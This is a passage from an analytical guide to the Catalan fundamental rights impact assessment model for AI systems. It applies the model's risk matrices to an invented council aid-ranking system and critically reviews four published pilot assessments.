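The organisation weighs competing rights against each other at a later stage. For example, the university team accepted some impact on privacy and data protection because of the benefits for the right to education. That judgement can make an impact acceptable, but it doesn't change the rating. Similarly, Mantelero and colleagues say that if the law requires a feature that affects a right, the organisation should regard the potential risk as acceptable to the extent that the system meets the legal requirement.

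The method bans offsetting between rights, but within a single right it allows one rating to offset another. A very grave harm that is easy to overcome gets only medium severity. The university's system had a very high likelihood of affecting students' privacy, but the low severity brought the overall impact down to medium. If the final matrix treats likelihood and severity alike, a harm with a low likelihood and very high severity, such as a rare but fatal error, also comes out as medium. Readers of a report should therefore look at the four ratings behind each label.

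### The town council's rating for non-discrimination

The harm in question is too low a rank for applicants from the two neighbourhoods. The council rates the four indicators as follows:

- **Probability: high.** The training data contain a higher share of refusals for these neighbourhoods, and the model uses the neighbourhood as an input.
- **Exposure: medium.** The two neighbourhoods send in 500 of the 2,000 applications, which is "some" of the people subject to the system.
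- **Gravity: high.** A household that wrongly gets a low rank may lose its electricity or its home, and the applicants are already in difficulty.
- **Effort: medium.** Applicants can appeal, and a caseworker can move an application up while there is money in the fund. This costs them time, worry and perhaps late fees.

High probability and medium exposure give medium likelihood. High gravity and medium effort give medium severity. Medium likelihood and medium severity give a medium overall impact on non-discrimination. The ATENEA case contains examples of all three combinations, and no other case contradicts them, so the disputed cells don't affect the result.

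They matter as soon as the council revises one rating. The next table shows each indicator moved by one level, with the other three unchanged.

| Change | Likelihood | Severity | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Probability down to medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Probability up to very high | High | Medium | Medium or high |
| Exposure down to low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
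| Exposure up to high | High | Medium | Medium or high |
| Gravity down to medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Gravity up to very high | Medium | High | Medium or high |
| Effort down to low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Effort up to high | Medium | High | Medium or high |

Lowering any one rating does not change the likelihood, the severity or the overall impact. Raising any one rating increases either the likelihood or the severity to high. The overall impact then stays at medium if the final matrix works as it does in the university's case, but rises to high if it works as it does in ATENEA's.

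Effort is the most doubtful of the four ratings. A family that applies in October and wins its appeal in January may find the fund empty. Economic loss is one of the model's examples of high effort, so the council could reasonably rate effort as high. The right's priority would then be medium or high, depending on the disputed cell. The council should record this doubt in the assessment, because the label alone won't show it.

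### How the method behaves

Four indicators with four levels each allow 256 combinations of ratings, and these lead to only four results. Filling the gaps in each version of the final matrix from the other gives the following counts:

| Overall impact | As in the university and company cases | As in the cancer and ATENEA cases |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 51 | 9 |
| Medium | 127 | 127 |
| High | 51 | 93 |
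| Very high | 27 | 27 |

In both versions, almost half of the 256 combinations come out as medium. Real systems won't be spread evenly over them, so the counts don't predict how many systems will get each label. But leaving the middle level out of the scales does not seem to have kept results away from the middle. Seven of the 16 cells in the likelihood matrix give medium, as do seven of the 16 in the severity matrix. An organisation with three or four rights rated "medium" will often have to go back to the underlying ratings to decide which to deal with first.

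Although only two pairs are disputed, the choice between the two versions changes the result for 84 of the 256 combinations, about a third, and always by one level.

The tool rates exposure mainly by the share of the identified population that could be harmed. If a pilot project has 10 users and could harm 9 of them, that is "most" or "almost all", so exposure is high or very high. If a national system has a million users and could harm 50,000 of them, that is 5%, so exposure is low, or at most medium if the assessor doesn't consider 50,000 a small number. The national system would rank below the pilot project either way, even though it could harm more than 5,000 times as many people.

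One reason to use shares is that a small town would otherwise always get a low exposure rating, however badly its system treated residents, and people in a small project have the same rights as anyone else. A share also gives a deployer information about its own system that a head count does not. But anyone comparing reports from different organisations, such as a ministry deciding which systems to inspect first, needs the head count too, so the council should write "500 of 2,000 applicants a year" next to "medium".

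The share of people exposed also depends on which population it is measured against, and the published cases are not consistent about this. When the cancer team rated discrimination, it considered patients from the ethnic groups concerned, found that the risk applied to all of them, and rated exposure as very high. The ATENEA team considered all users, found that only a limited number had speech or language difficulties, and rated exposure as medium.

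If the town council counted people the way the cancer team did, it would include only the 500 applicants from the two neighbourhoods. All of them are exposed, so exposure would be rated very high. Combined with a high probability rating, this would make likelihood very high and raise the overall impact from medium to high, even though the system and the harm would be the same.

The model's definition of exposure favours counting all 2,000 applicants, since the system ranks them all. But discrimination often affects a minority, and if the minority is small, counting all applicants makes exposure low. On the reconstructed matrices, low exposure limits likelihood to medium, even if the harm is very likely, and overall impact to high, even if the harm is irreversible. A system that was almost certain to do permanent harm to a small ethnic group could therefore never get the top rating. An organisation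 could explain in the description of the impact that everyone in the group is exposed, and give the rating for both populations.

**Differences between assessors**

Two competent people can read the same facts and choose different levels, because "some", "significant" and "serious" have no fixed limits. The head of social services may rate a two-week delay as a significant harm, while a tenants' association that has seen evictions rates it as serious, and the wording of the scale supports both.

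None of the published cases had two teams rate the same system separately, so they can't show how far independent assessors would agree. A council can easily test this itself by having two or three people rate the same right without seeing each other's answers, then compare their reasons. If they disagree about probability, they may need more data. If they disagree about gravity, they may need to consult a lawyer or talk to former applicants. If they still disagree, the council can enter the higher rating and record the other one.

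### The criticism of risk matrices

Matrices of this kind are common in safety, finance and data protection, but critics have long doubted whether they work. In the best-known criticism, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox compared the labels with a numerical measure of risk (probability multiplied by the size of the loss) and found several faults.

Risk matrices give the same label to risks of very different sizes, and a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. They can also give the higher label to the smaller risk. This is most likely when the more probable harms are less severe, and Cox showed that, in that situation, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The inputs also require subjective judgement, so two users can give opposite ratings to the same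 risk.

An invented example shows how a ranking can go wrong. Suppose an organisation defines medium likelihood as a chance of 10% to 40%, high likelihood as 40% to 70%, and medium severity as a loss of €1,000 to €10,000. One error has a 41% chance of costing a household €1,100, an expected loss of about €450. Another has a 39% chance of costing it €9,900, an expected loss of about €3,900. The first combines high likelihood with medium severity, and the second is medium on both. The final matrix, as the ATENEA team used it, rates the first error high and the second medium, although the second has more than eight times the expected loss. The university's version rates both medium, which still hides the difference.

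Defenders of the Catalan model can reply that Cox's standard doesn't apply to rights. Expected loss makes sense for money or days of lost production, but nobody has a number for the loss of equal treatment, so there is no true ranking to compare the matrix with. This answers the charge of mathematical error where the harm has no natural unit. If anything, it makes the problem of subjective inputs worse, because assessors have no figures to check a rating of "serious" against. Some harms to rights have consequences that an organisation can count, such as missed diagnoses or unpaid benefits, and it should put those figures next to the label.

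Mantelero and colleagues also defend a common scale by pointing to two uses. An organisation can compare the impacts on different rights, so that it knows where to act first. It can also see how the impact on a single right changes when some element of the system or its setting changes, for example when a change to a credit-scoring algorithm alters the system's effect on non-discrimination.

Cox's criticism still applies to the first purpose, because he found that matrices rank risks badly. A "high" for privacy and a "medium" for social assistance are a reason to look at privacy first, but a weak one if the ratings came from different specialists with different ideas of what "serious" means. Comparing two designs is safer because the right, the population and the assessors stay the same, so the assessors' idea of "serious" affects both ratings in the same way. The council could rate the ranking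 system with the neighbourhood as an input and again without it. However, the labels are coarse. If removing the neighbourhood lowered the probability from high to medium, the overall impact would still be medium, and the council would see the improvement only by comparing the probability ratings.

Any scale of this kind is also open to a legal objection. A court hearing a discrimination claim decides whether the organisation broke the law, and "only to a medium extent" is not a defence. The model's justification is that lawyers do distinguish degrees when they consider an interference's intensity, consequences and duration. That is a fair reason to rate gravity before anyone has suffered harm, but a low rating is not evidence that the system is lawful. If the council's lawyer concludes that using the neighbourhood amounts to indirect discrimination, the council has to deal with that whatever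 rating the program shows.

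## Choosing measures and recalculating the remaining risk

The town council has rated the impact on non-discrimination as medium but has not yet changed its system. In the last part of the program, the council enters measures for each right and re-rates probability, exposure, gravity and effort with those measures in place. The recalculated overall impact is the residual risk.

The Catalan model has two tables for this stage. The first lists each right with its likelihood, severity, overall impact and measures, and the second lists the likelihood, severity and overall impact that remain after the measures. Neither has a column for the evidence behind a lower rating, the person responsible or a deadline, so the organisation has to include these in the description of the measure.

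The model has no catalogue of measures. APDCAT earlier planned to automate mitigation, so users might expect version 1.0.0 to propose some. They can check the manual, but they should prepare their own measures in any case. The council would not learn from a stock suggestion such as "improve data quality" that its old refusals in two neighbourhoods are the problem.

Users can move freely between steps, so they can raise the first ratings after seeing the residual risk, which would make the measures look more effective. The council should therefore save a separate copy of the project as soon as it finishes the first ratings. At the end, it should export the report as a dated PDF, since anyone can edit the Word version later, and file the PDF with both copies of the project.

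### What each kind of measure can change

A measure can lower the overall impact only by lowering at least one of the four indicators.

| Kind of measure | Indicator | Why it helps | Example from the town council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | Probability | The system makes the harmful error less often | Retrain the model without the neighbourhood |
| Narrower scope | Exposure | The error can reach a smaller share of people | Take applications from the two neighbourhoods out of the ranking |
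| Limits on how staff use outputs | Gravity | A wrong output costs the person less | Open any application with an eviction or disconnection date first, whatever its rank |
| Quick correction or appeal | Effort | People can undo the harm sooner | Decide appeals within ten working days |

Human review can lower either probability or effort, depending on when it happens. If a caseworker corrects a wrong rank before the money runs out, the harm never occurs, so probability falls. If the caseworker corrects it after a refusal, the review only makes the family's harm easier to reverse, so effort falls. A notice telling applicants that the council uses AI lowers none of the four ratings unless it also helps them appeal.

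Narrowing the scope can raise the exposure rating, because exposure is measured as a share of the people subject to the system. If the council limited the ranking to a part of town that includes the two neighbourhoods and accounts for 800 applications, the neighbourhoods' 500 applications would be "most" of the total. Exposure would then rise from medium to high. A narrower scope lowers the rating only if it mainly removes people the system could harm.

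A measure that protects one right can harm another. For example, recording where applicants come from could help the council test its ranking for ethnic bias, but it would also increase the risk to data protection. The council therefore has to rate all three rights again.

### The town council's second rating

The council plans three measures against discrimination:

- The supplier retrains the model without the neighbourhood as an input.
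- Each week a caseworker reads every application in the bottom fifth of the ranking, about 400 a year, and moves up any that the system has ranked too low. These files are mixed with others and don't show the score, so the caseworker can't simply defer to it.
- The council decides appeals within ten working days and holds back part of the fund to pay those that succeed.

It expects the first two measures to lower probability from high to low, and the third to lower effort from medium to low. Each change needs evidence.

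The council can't test the retrained model by changing only the addresses again. The new model doesn't use the neighbourhood, so the test would show no difference even if the model were still biased. The model still learns from the old refusals, and other inputs can stand in for the neighbourhood. For example, earlier applications can do so because people from that neighbourhood had more of them refused.

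A better test is to have caseworkers judge the urgency of last year's applications without seeing addresses or scores, and compare how the model ranks households they judged equally urgent. If households from the two neighbourhoods still rank well below the others, the council has no grounds for lowering the probability. The council needs to keep the addresses on file for this test, even though the model no longer uses them.

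To test the staff review, the council could run a two-month trial and count the files that caseworkers moved up. A count of zero might mean that the ranking was right or that nobody read the files carefully. The council could find out which by adding a few applications already known to be urgent.

For each appeal, the council needs the dates of filing, decision and payment. It should also check whether people from the two neighbourhoods use the procedure, since a fast procedure doesn't help families who don't know about it.

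If the evidence supports all the changes, the ratings shift as follows. The last row adds a fourth measure, the rule that caseworkers open applications with an eviction or disconnection date before any others. Exposure stays at medium in every row.

| Measures in place | Probability | Gravity | Effort | Likelihood | Severity | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
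| Neighbourhood removed | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Staff review added | Low | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Low or medium |
| Fast appeal added | Low | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low or medium |
| Deadline rule added | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The three planned measures would bring the risk to low likelihood and medium severity, a combination whose rating in the final matrix is disputed. If the program follows the cancer and ATENEA teams' version, the label won't change, even though the harm would be much less likely.

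The fast appeal doesn't change any of the combined levels, because high gravity gives medium severity whether effort is medium or low. It would have lowered severity from high to medium if the council had settled its doubts about effort by rating it high at first. The model's second table has no room for the four separate ratings, so the council should record them in the text of the report.

The deadline rule lowers gravity because a wrong rank can no longer delay help for a household about to lose its home or electricity. For other households, a wrong rank can still mean a late payment or none, which the council rates as a significant harm rather than a serious one. With this rule, the overall impact is low in both versions, assuming that two low ratings combine to give a low impact.

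### What to do with the risk that remains

Mantelero and colleagues expect organisations to rate the risks, choose measures and rate the risks again, repeating this until the residual risk is acceptable. They regard the assessment as a tool for designing a system rather than a check on a finished one. An organisation can therefore compare several designs before launch and choose the one that best respects people's rights.

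The model doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so the organisation has to decide on one and should record who made the decision. It can redesign the system and rate it again, abandon the use, or justify the interference with the right.

Another round of ratings need not take long. In the Catalan project, people with suitable experience could complete a first round, including choosing measures and rating the risks again, in two or three meetings of three hours each. Retraining a model or running a two-month trial takes longer, and a council that has already announced a launch date will be tempted to skip that work.

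Abandoning a system is harder once an organisation has paid for it. CECU (2025), the Spanish consumer federation, argued in a policy brief that these assessments should include "the possibility to halt deployments". No rating in the Catalan model, even "very high", requires an organisation to stop. The council could commit itself in advance by writing down which test result would end the project and putting a matching exit clause in the supplier's contract. If the test produced that result, the council would go back to a simpler method, such as sorting applications by disconnection date.

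**The balancing test**

The third option is to accept an impact because a competing right or interest matters more, which Mantelero and colleagues call the balancing test. It comes after the ratings and doesn't change them, because it compares the importance of two interests, not the likelihood or severity of the harm. For example, a system's good purpose doesn't reduce the loss of privacy it causes.

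Keeping the two judgements apart also helps in practice. If a good purpose could turn a high impact into a low one, readers of the report couldn't tell a mild harm from a grave one that the organisation had decided to accept. The organisation would also have less reason to look for further measures. The justification can also disappear while the harm stays the same. If the town doubled its emergency fund and could help everyone promptly, it would have little reason to rank applicants, but the system would still be profiling them.

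The test is open to abuse because the people who want the system often do the weighing. Article 52 of the Charter makes abuse harder by requiring any limitation of a right to have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. The limitation must also be necessary and proportionate, and genuinely serve a general interest or protect the rights of others.

If the impact on data protection remains medium after all the measures, the council might argue that the ranking gets help to urgent cases sooner, which serves the right to social assistance. To show that the profiling is necessary, it would have to compare the ranking with less intrusive methods. If sorting by disconnection date finds the urgent cases just as well, the argument fails.

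The council would find it even harder to justify keeping the neighbourhood in the model. Saving caseworkers' time is a weak reason for treating applicants unequally, and helping other households faster doesn't justify this if the model works as well without the neighbourhood.

### How this stage goes wrong

Organisations can easily lower a rating without proof, because the program accepts whatever level they enter. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) warns that the temptation to reduce the assessment to a checklist is "strong and inherently dangerous", which applies especially to this tool. Low ratings offer little protection if a regulator examines the basis for them. Rijo (2026) notes in *DPIA* that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low in a data protection assessment and still received a fine under the GDPR article that requires such assessments.

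A reviewer can spot an unsupported rating by reading the reason next to it. For example, "Staff training provided" names a measure but doesn't show that errors became rarer. A rating is also suspect if the measure can't affect the indicator, as when an appeal procedure is credited with lowering probability.

Some organisations count planned measures as if they were already working. Mantelero and colleagues tell organisations to estimate the effects of measures in advance when choosing between them, but an estimate is only a forecast until the measure is in place. Signs of this mistake are measures described in the future tense and completion dates later than the date of the residual rating. The council can avoid it by giving two ratings, one for the system as it stands today and one for when the measures are in place. If the council launches the system before the appeal procedure is ready,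 the effort rating stays at medium.

Measures without an owner or a date often don't happen. Phrases such as "the council will ensure" and "regular reviews" are typical signs that one is missing. A useful entry would read "the head of social services starts the weekly review on 1 March and reports the number of corrected ranks every quarter". A reviewer then knows whom to ask for the latest figure.

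The last common fault is to treat the finished report as permanent. Mantelero and colleagues want organisations to monitor a system in use and reassess it when changes in technology, society or the setting affect the risk or the effectiveness of the measures. Such changes can also threaten rights that the first assessment left out. For the council, several events should prompt a new assessment:

- The supplier retrains or replaces the model.
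- Applications rise from 2,000 to 3,000 a year, so the bottom fifth grows from 400 to 600 and the reviewer can't keep up.
- The fund runs out in September instead of late in the year, leaving less time to correct mistakes.
- Caseworkers stop opening applications near the bottom of the ranking.

A reviewer can check whether an organisation has missed a change like these by comparing the version number and models recorded in Step 1 with those now in use, and the number of applications in the report with last year's figure. If any of these differ and the only report on file predates the launch, its residual risk was calculated for a system or setting that no longer exists.

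## Four published assessments and what they changed

The four assessments published with the Catalan model deal with real systems, unlike the invented example of the town council. One system predicts which students will drop out of university, another ranks employees for internal vacancies, a third predicts how cancer patients will respond to treatment, and the fourth lets older people make calls and appointments by voice. The dropout case is the best evidence that an assessment can change a design, because it describes particular features before and after the discussion.

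### How the group ran the trial

Each assessment went through four rounds:

1. An expert in the organisation, usually the data protection officer, drafted a first analysis, with most attention to the planning phase.
2. The expert discussed the draft with a specialist in fundamental rights impact assessments.
3. Experts from all the organisations in the project discussed it as a group.
4. The organisation's own experts made the final revision.

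The university team found the group discussion especially useful because people from other sectors saw different problems with each right. In its award entry, APDCAT similarly recommends using mixed teams and involving internal experts throughout.

A first round takes experienced people two or three meetings of three hours each. Mantelero and colleagues conclude from this that a well-designed assessment doesn't place an excessive burden on organisations. DigiMed describes the same result as "limited effort".

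The six to nine hours cover only meetings. Mantelero and colleagues don't give the number of participants or the total hours for any case, but with five people, the meetings alone would take 30 to 45 hours of staff time. Preparing a draft and getting error rates from a supplier would add to this. A town council without a specialist to correct its first draft should allow more time.

Simón Castellano writes that the method provides for review by an independent external expert, to add objectivity. In the trial, the reviewers came from outside the organisation being assessed, but those in the group discussion were testing the same method on their own systems. They could spot a missing right or a weak reason, but they were less likely than an outside auditor to conclude that the method itself didn't work.

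### The system that predicts student dropout

The platform estimates each student's risk of leaving university so that a tutor can offer help in time. It learns from the records of earlier students who graduated or left. For current students, it uses information from their previous school and enrolment forms, their academic results, and circumstances such as a job or a grant. It puts students into groups before their courses begin and can move them between groups as new results come in.

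In the original design, dashboards showed a student's situation in green, yellow or red. The limits in the Croatian edition can't all be right. Green means a more than 80% probability of staying, and red a more than 50% probability of dropping out. Yellow means "between 20% and 60%", without specifying which probability. On either reading, a student with a 55% risk of dropping out is both yellow and red. If yellow refers to staying, a student with a 30% risk of dropping out also gets no colour. The mistake may come from the translation, but these limits are unsuitable for copying into another system.

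The team made four changes while it was assessing the project:

- It excluded health data about special educational needs and disabilities, which it had considered using.
- Only tutors can see individual forecasts.
- Teachers see only totals for their classes, so that they don't unconsciously stigmatise the few students who are doing badly.
- Students no longer see their own colour, because it could cause stress or anxiety.

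Each of these design changes affects what a particular person can see or what the model can learn. But the team also carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which led to changes too, and the published case doesn't separate the effects of the two assessments. Restricting teachers to class totals could have come from either. Removing the students' colour code to protect their mental health is harder to attribute to a DPIA, so it is the clearest sign that the wider assessment made a difference.

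The team did not carry all the changes through to the planning questionnaire. Section A still lists students, along with teachers, tutors and managers, among the people who will see information on the dashboards. A developer who worked from that answer could build the screen the team had decided to remove.

| Right | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort | Overall impact | After measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
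| Human dignity | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Private and family life | High | Very high | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Data protection | Medium | Very high | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Non-discrimination | Medium | Very high | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

On dignity, the team was concerned that the model lacked information about some students, such as those who had asked for adjustments to teaching or had poor access to technology, so its predictions might not reflect their situation. Excluding health data protects students' privacy but may make this problem worse, because the model can't allow for a disability that isn't in its data. The team also noticed that the system had no data on events such as the death of a close relative. It recommended that staff consider each student's case individually and that the developers think about adding such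 events to the model. Adding them could improve the predictions but would require collecting more sensitive information.

To protect dignity, the team decided that the model should only support decisions, that students should not receive their risk rates, and that staff should get guidance on using the system. To protect privacy, it ruled out using students' messages and other interactions with teachers or each other. To protect personal data, it gave tutors full access and teachers only class totals.

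Only the overall impact rating for dignity fell. Likelihood fell by one level for each of the other rights, which was not enough to change their overall impact ratings. The team gave no reasons for its second ratings and said that estimating the remaining risk was one of the hardest parts of the work.

The second rating for non-discrimination is especially hard to justify because all three measures are periodic reviews of the data, the profiling criteria and the model. A review can find bias but doesn't correct it, and the case includes no test results or dates. The effort rating for privacy is also doubtful. The team chose "low" because staff have a duty to protect students' rights, but that duty doesn't help a student whose tutor has already formed an opinion from a misleading forecast.

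### Whether the system affected the right to education

The team had set aside the right to education, in Article 14 of the Charter, because the system doesn't limit access to education. APDCAT's director, Meritxell Borràs, disagreed. She told Ara in November 2025 that the traffic-light code had discouraged both teachers and students, "and the right to education was affected".

The newspaper reported that the psychological effect arose in practice, but according to the published assessment, the team foresaw it and changed the dashboards during its discussions. The assessment includes no results from a trial with students. Borràs may have described a predicted harm as if it had occurred, or she may have known of a test that the team didn't publish.

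Borràs has the better argument on the legal question. Article 14 gives everyone a right to education as well as access to vocational and continuing training, so it covers more than admission. A student who takes a red mark as a final verdict and stops attending lectures still has a place at the university but is learning less. At the selection stage, the team only had to decide whether the system might affect the right, and that possibility was enough to keep the right on the list.

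In Section B, the team listed pressure on students and damage to how they see themselves under human dignity. But when it rated dignity, it described only the harm from missing information, and it rated exposure as low because that problem affected few students. It never rated the harm from discouragement, which could affect anyone with a yellow or red mark. The team still removed the colour code because of that harm, and this was the most visible design change.

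Leaving out education also distorted the balancing test, in which the team accepted some impact on privacy because of the benefits for education. If the system can also harm education, the organisation has to subtract that harm from the benefit, which it can't do if nobody has assessed the harm.

The disagreement is visible only because the team wrote down its reason. A reviewer can infer from "does not limit access" that the team considered admission but perhaps not motivation or the quality of teaching. An organisation should therefore record which part of a right it considered before setting the right aside. It can also list the same harm under two rights, because the method never adds the ratings together.

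### Cancer treatment based on medical images

The cancer system predicts how a patient will respond to a treatment, what side effects to expect, and how the patient's condition will develop over the next five years. It is meant to help doctors avoid unnecessary treatment, which is frequent in some common cancers. The disease appears in the assessment only as "cancer X".

The team rated the impact on health in four scenarios, based on whether patients are inside or outside Europe and whether follow-up checks can correct the system's error for their disease. The table includes the least and most serious scenarios. The other two have the same overall impact as the most serious one, both before and after measures.

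| Right | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort | Overall impact | After measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Low | Very high | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Non-discrimination | High | Very high | Very high | High | Very high | Medium |
| Health: European patients, correctable error | Medium | Very high | Very high | Medium | High | Medium |
| Health: other patients, error not correctable | High | Very high | Very high | High | Very high | High |

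Splitting the rating was a good decision, because a single rating for health would have either overstated the risk to some patients or understated it for others. A hospital can also use the four scenarios to see where it most needs to check the system's advice. Other teams could use the same approach when a system is less reliable for one group.

The impact on discrimination fell from very high to medium, the largest fall in the four cases. This depends on a single measure, expanding the training data so that relevant groups are no longer under-represented. The team expected this to reduce both probability and effort to low. More varied data could well make errors rarer, but the team published no accuracy figures for different ethnic groups. The demographic data it listed were sex, age and country. Without data on ethnicity, it would struggle to check whether the system worked equally well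 for a minority within one country.

The lower effort rating is a mistake. It should reflect the effort required of the people affected, but the team rated how hard it would be for developers to adapt or retrain the algorithm. Better training data won't help a patient who has already received the wrong treatment. If the team had kept effort at "high", severity would have remained "very high" and the overall impact after measures would have been "high". The ATENEA team made the same mistake when it based its effort rating for discrimination on the need to adapt the voice assistant.

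For health, the proposed measures mostly involve telling doctors what kinds of error the system makes, which diseases progress quickly, and that they should consider the scanner's error rate. A doctor who knows this may catch a wrong prediction, but the team lowered the probability by a full level in every scenario without testing whether doctors catch such errors.

The first ratings counted some safeguards that did not exist yet. The low probability rating for data protection relied on ethics and data protection assessments, but the team wrote in the questionnaire that it would set up the ethics committee and still had to carry out the data protection impact assessment.

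It is also unclear how much the assessment changed the project. Borràs told Ara that the system had used information only from white patients, and that this finding led to expanding the study to other continents. The published description already includes a second phase outside Europe but does not specify whether it was originally planned. It mentions eight health centres but names only three locations, one each in Asia, Africa and South America. In that phase, the developers would test the system on patients elsewhere, whereas the measure against discrimination calls for new training data. Testing can reveal a difference in accuracy, but the developers would have to retrain the model to reduce it.

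The team said that what a right protects can vary between legal traditions, so assessing a system in equal detail inside and outside the EU would require a comparison of laws that most organisations can't afford. It asked for guidance on the minimum content of each right, worldwide or by region. It also had trouble finding people who understood medical AI and could take part without risking confidentiality.

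### The ATENEA voice assistant

Older people operate the ATENEA tablet entirely by voice. They can use it to call relatives or the emergency services, make medical and social services appointments, and get reminders to take medicine. Technology companies and social organisations were developing it with public bodies, and the project was in a pilot phase when the team wrote the assessment.

| Right | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort | Overall impact | After measures |
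|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Medium | Very high | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium | Very high | High | High | Medium |
| Health care | Low | Very high | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Social assistance | Low | Very high | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Access to services of general economic interest | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

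The tablet keeps what it hears on the device until the user says "Hello ATENEA". It then sends the conversation to the cloud, which processes it and stores it to train the algorithm. The main data protection measures were to keep voice identification optional, rule out building profiles from people's use of the services, and publish information about the training data. The team had already cited optional voice identification in the first analysis as a reason the risk was limited, so listing it again as a measure counts the same protection twice.

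The measures against discrimination are more troubling. The assistant may not understand people who have speech difficulties or speak Catalan or Spanish poorly. The team proposed training it to handle some of these situations, which would help. But the team also proposed limiting who could use the device, and lowered exposure from medium to low partly because fewer people would then be affected.

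Suppose 100 people want a tablet and 20 of them have speech difficulties. If the project turns those 20 away, they get no assistant, and the exposure rating falls because hardly any of the remaining users will face the problem. Excluding them may be safer than giving them a device that can't understand an emergency call, but it doesn't remove the discrimination. The assessment should have counted everyone who would otherwise be eligible, and the project should have offered the people it excluded another way to get the same help.

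Under access to services, the team recognised that some people might miss out because public bodies lacked money or because nobody had told them about the project, but it didn't mention people excluded because of their speech. It sensibly left this impact at medium after the measures, since the outcome depended on government funding, which the project didn't control.

Two of the second ratings contain errors that a reviewer could find by comparing the tables. For health care and social assistance, the team wrote that gravity had fallen from very high to high, but it had already rated gravity as high the first time. For social assistance, it also claimed to have lowered effort from medium to low, although effort had been low from the start. The overall impact doesn't change, but part of the reported improvement did not occur. Users will avoid this kind of mistake more easily if the program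 displays the first ratings beside the second.

### Decision support for filling vacancies

The fourth system is a set of four machine-learning models that a company uses when filling certain posts internally. They predict how suitable each employee is for a vacancy, based on job level, duties, productivity, quality and compliance records, and the size and type of the workplace. Human resources staff see a ranking, which can include employees who haven't applied, and decide how to use it. The system makes no appointments.

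| Right | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Low | Very high | Low | Medium | Low |
| Non-discrimination and gender equality | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Workers' right to information and consultation | Low | Very high | Low | Low | Low |

The company attributed the low results to controls it already had. Its development method includes 144 controls from the Spanish data protection agency's guide to auditing AI, and its legal, data and security teams review each system. It considered further measures unnecessary for data protection and workers' information. For discrimination, it added training so that human resources staff would not rely too heavily on the ranking.

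It is correct to count working controls in the first rating. But the company wrote that it had verified the system was free of bias, and it published neither the test nor the results. The models learn from earlier selections, and an input that seems objective can reproduce old inequalities. For example, productivity figures might look worse for someone who has recently returned from parental leave. A reviewer would need to know how the ranking treats men and women with comparable experience.

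The company did rate effort from the employee's point of view, choosing "high" for discrimination because an error might be discovered only after someone else had taken the job. The cancer and ATENEA teams would have avoided their mistake by reasoning the same way.

The assessment has no second set of ratings, even for discrimination, so readers can't tell what effect the company expected from the training. It also records no change to the design. The earlier controls may already have dealt with the problems, or this assessment may not have been thorough enough to reveal any.

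### How the choice of matrix affects the results

Some results depend on which of the two versions of the final matrix a team used. The next table shows only the results that change when each team's published likelihood and severity are applied to the version it didn't use. Gaps in one version are filled from the other.

| Case and right | Impact before and after, as published | With the other version |
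|---|---|---|
| Dropout: human dignity | Medium, then low | Medium, then medium |
| Dropout: data protection | Medium, then medium | High, then medium |
| Dropout: non-discrimination | Medium, then medium | High, then medium |
| Vacancies: all three rights | Low, no second rating | Medium, no second rating |
| Cancer: data protection | Medium, then medium | Medium, then low |
| Cancer: health, the two middle scenarios | Very high, then high | Very high, then medium |
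| ATENEA: data protection | High, then medium | Medium, then low |
| ATENEA: non-discrimination | High, then medium | High, then low |
| ATENEA: health care and social assistance | Medium, then medium | Low, then low |

At least one result changes for 12 of the 15 rights the four teams rated. In the dropout case, the published results show that the measures improved only the impact on dignity. With the other version, they improve the impacts on data protection and non-discrimination, but not on dignity. The company's three low impacts all become medium, which would make it harder to argue that existing controls were sufficient.

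Users of the program could also draw the wrong conclusion by comparing their results with a published case. A council that gets "medium" for data protection can't conclude that its system is riskier than the company's vacancy tool until it compares the four ratings behind each label.

### How strong the evidence is

Mantelero and colleagues present the cases as the participants wrote them and don't offer them as best practice. Each team could develop the template in its own way, so some analyses are much longer than others. Publishing imperfect work was useful because outsiders can see where people misunderstood the method. But a beginner might treat the cases as model answers. Someone who copies the ATENEA team's reasoning could lower a discrimination rating by excluding the people who face discrimination.

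The working group left out some assessments because they were confidential, though Mantelero and colleagues say these had a relevant effect on the design of the AI systems. If so, the four published cases may understate how much the method can change a system's design, but nobody outside the group can check the unpublished ones. An organisation might also be more willing to publish an assessment that found few problems.

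No one appears to have published a study in which independent teams separately assessed one of these systems, or in which researchers followed any of the four after deployment to see whether the predicted harms occurred. Simón Castellano discusses the four pilots as a test of whether organisations can apply the model, and reports no results of either kind. He argues that these assessments should have some independent verification, as environmental assessments often do.

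The vacancy tool would be a good place to start, because the company appears to have put it into use. Researchers could compare the rankings with the people who got the jobs, and check whether staff ever chose someone the system had ranked low. For the dropout system, they would need to find out whether tutors helped the students the model had flagged, and how many of those students stayed.

In its award entry, APDCAT says the cases demonstrate "an effective risk analysis and management that protects fundamental rights". When it presented the same projects in Colombia in May 2025, it said only that the assessments had made it possible to identify risks, as a preliminary step to mitigating them. The evidence supports the more modest description. The teams found plausible problems and at least one changed its design, but none measured whether people were better protected afterwards.

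More cases would help, especially from organisations that had no part in developing the method. After a presentation in Brazil, APDCAT said the working group had tested the model in five real cases. APDCAT also invited proposals for new cases and promised to keep publishing results. Its award entry links to that announcement but mentions only four cases. The fifth does not appear to have been published and may be one of the confidential assessments.

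Borràs also gave Ara the example of AI that helps decide who receives loans or financial aid. She warned that it could treat people unfairly because they live in a poorer neighbourhood, instead of considering their individual circumstances. The example doesn't match any of the four published cases, and the newspaper doesn't identify it as the fifth.

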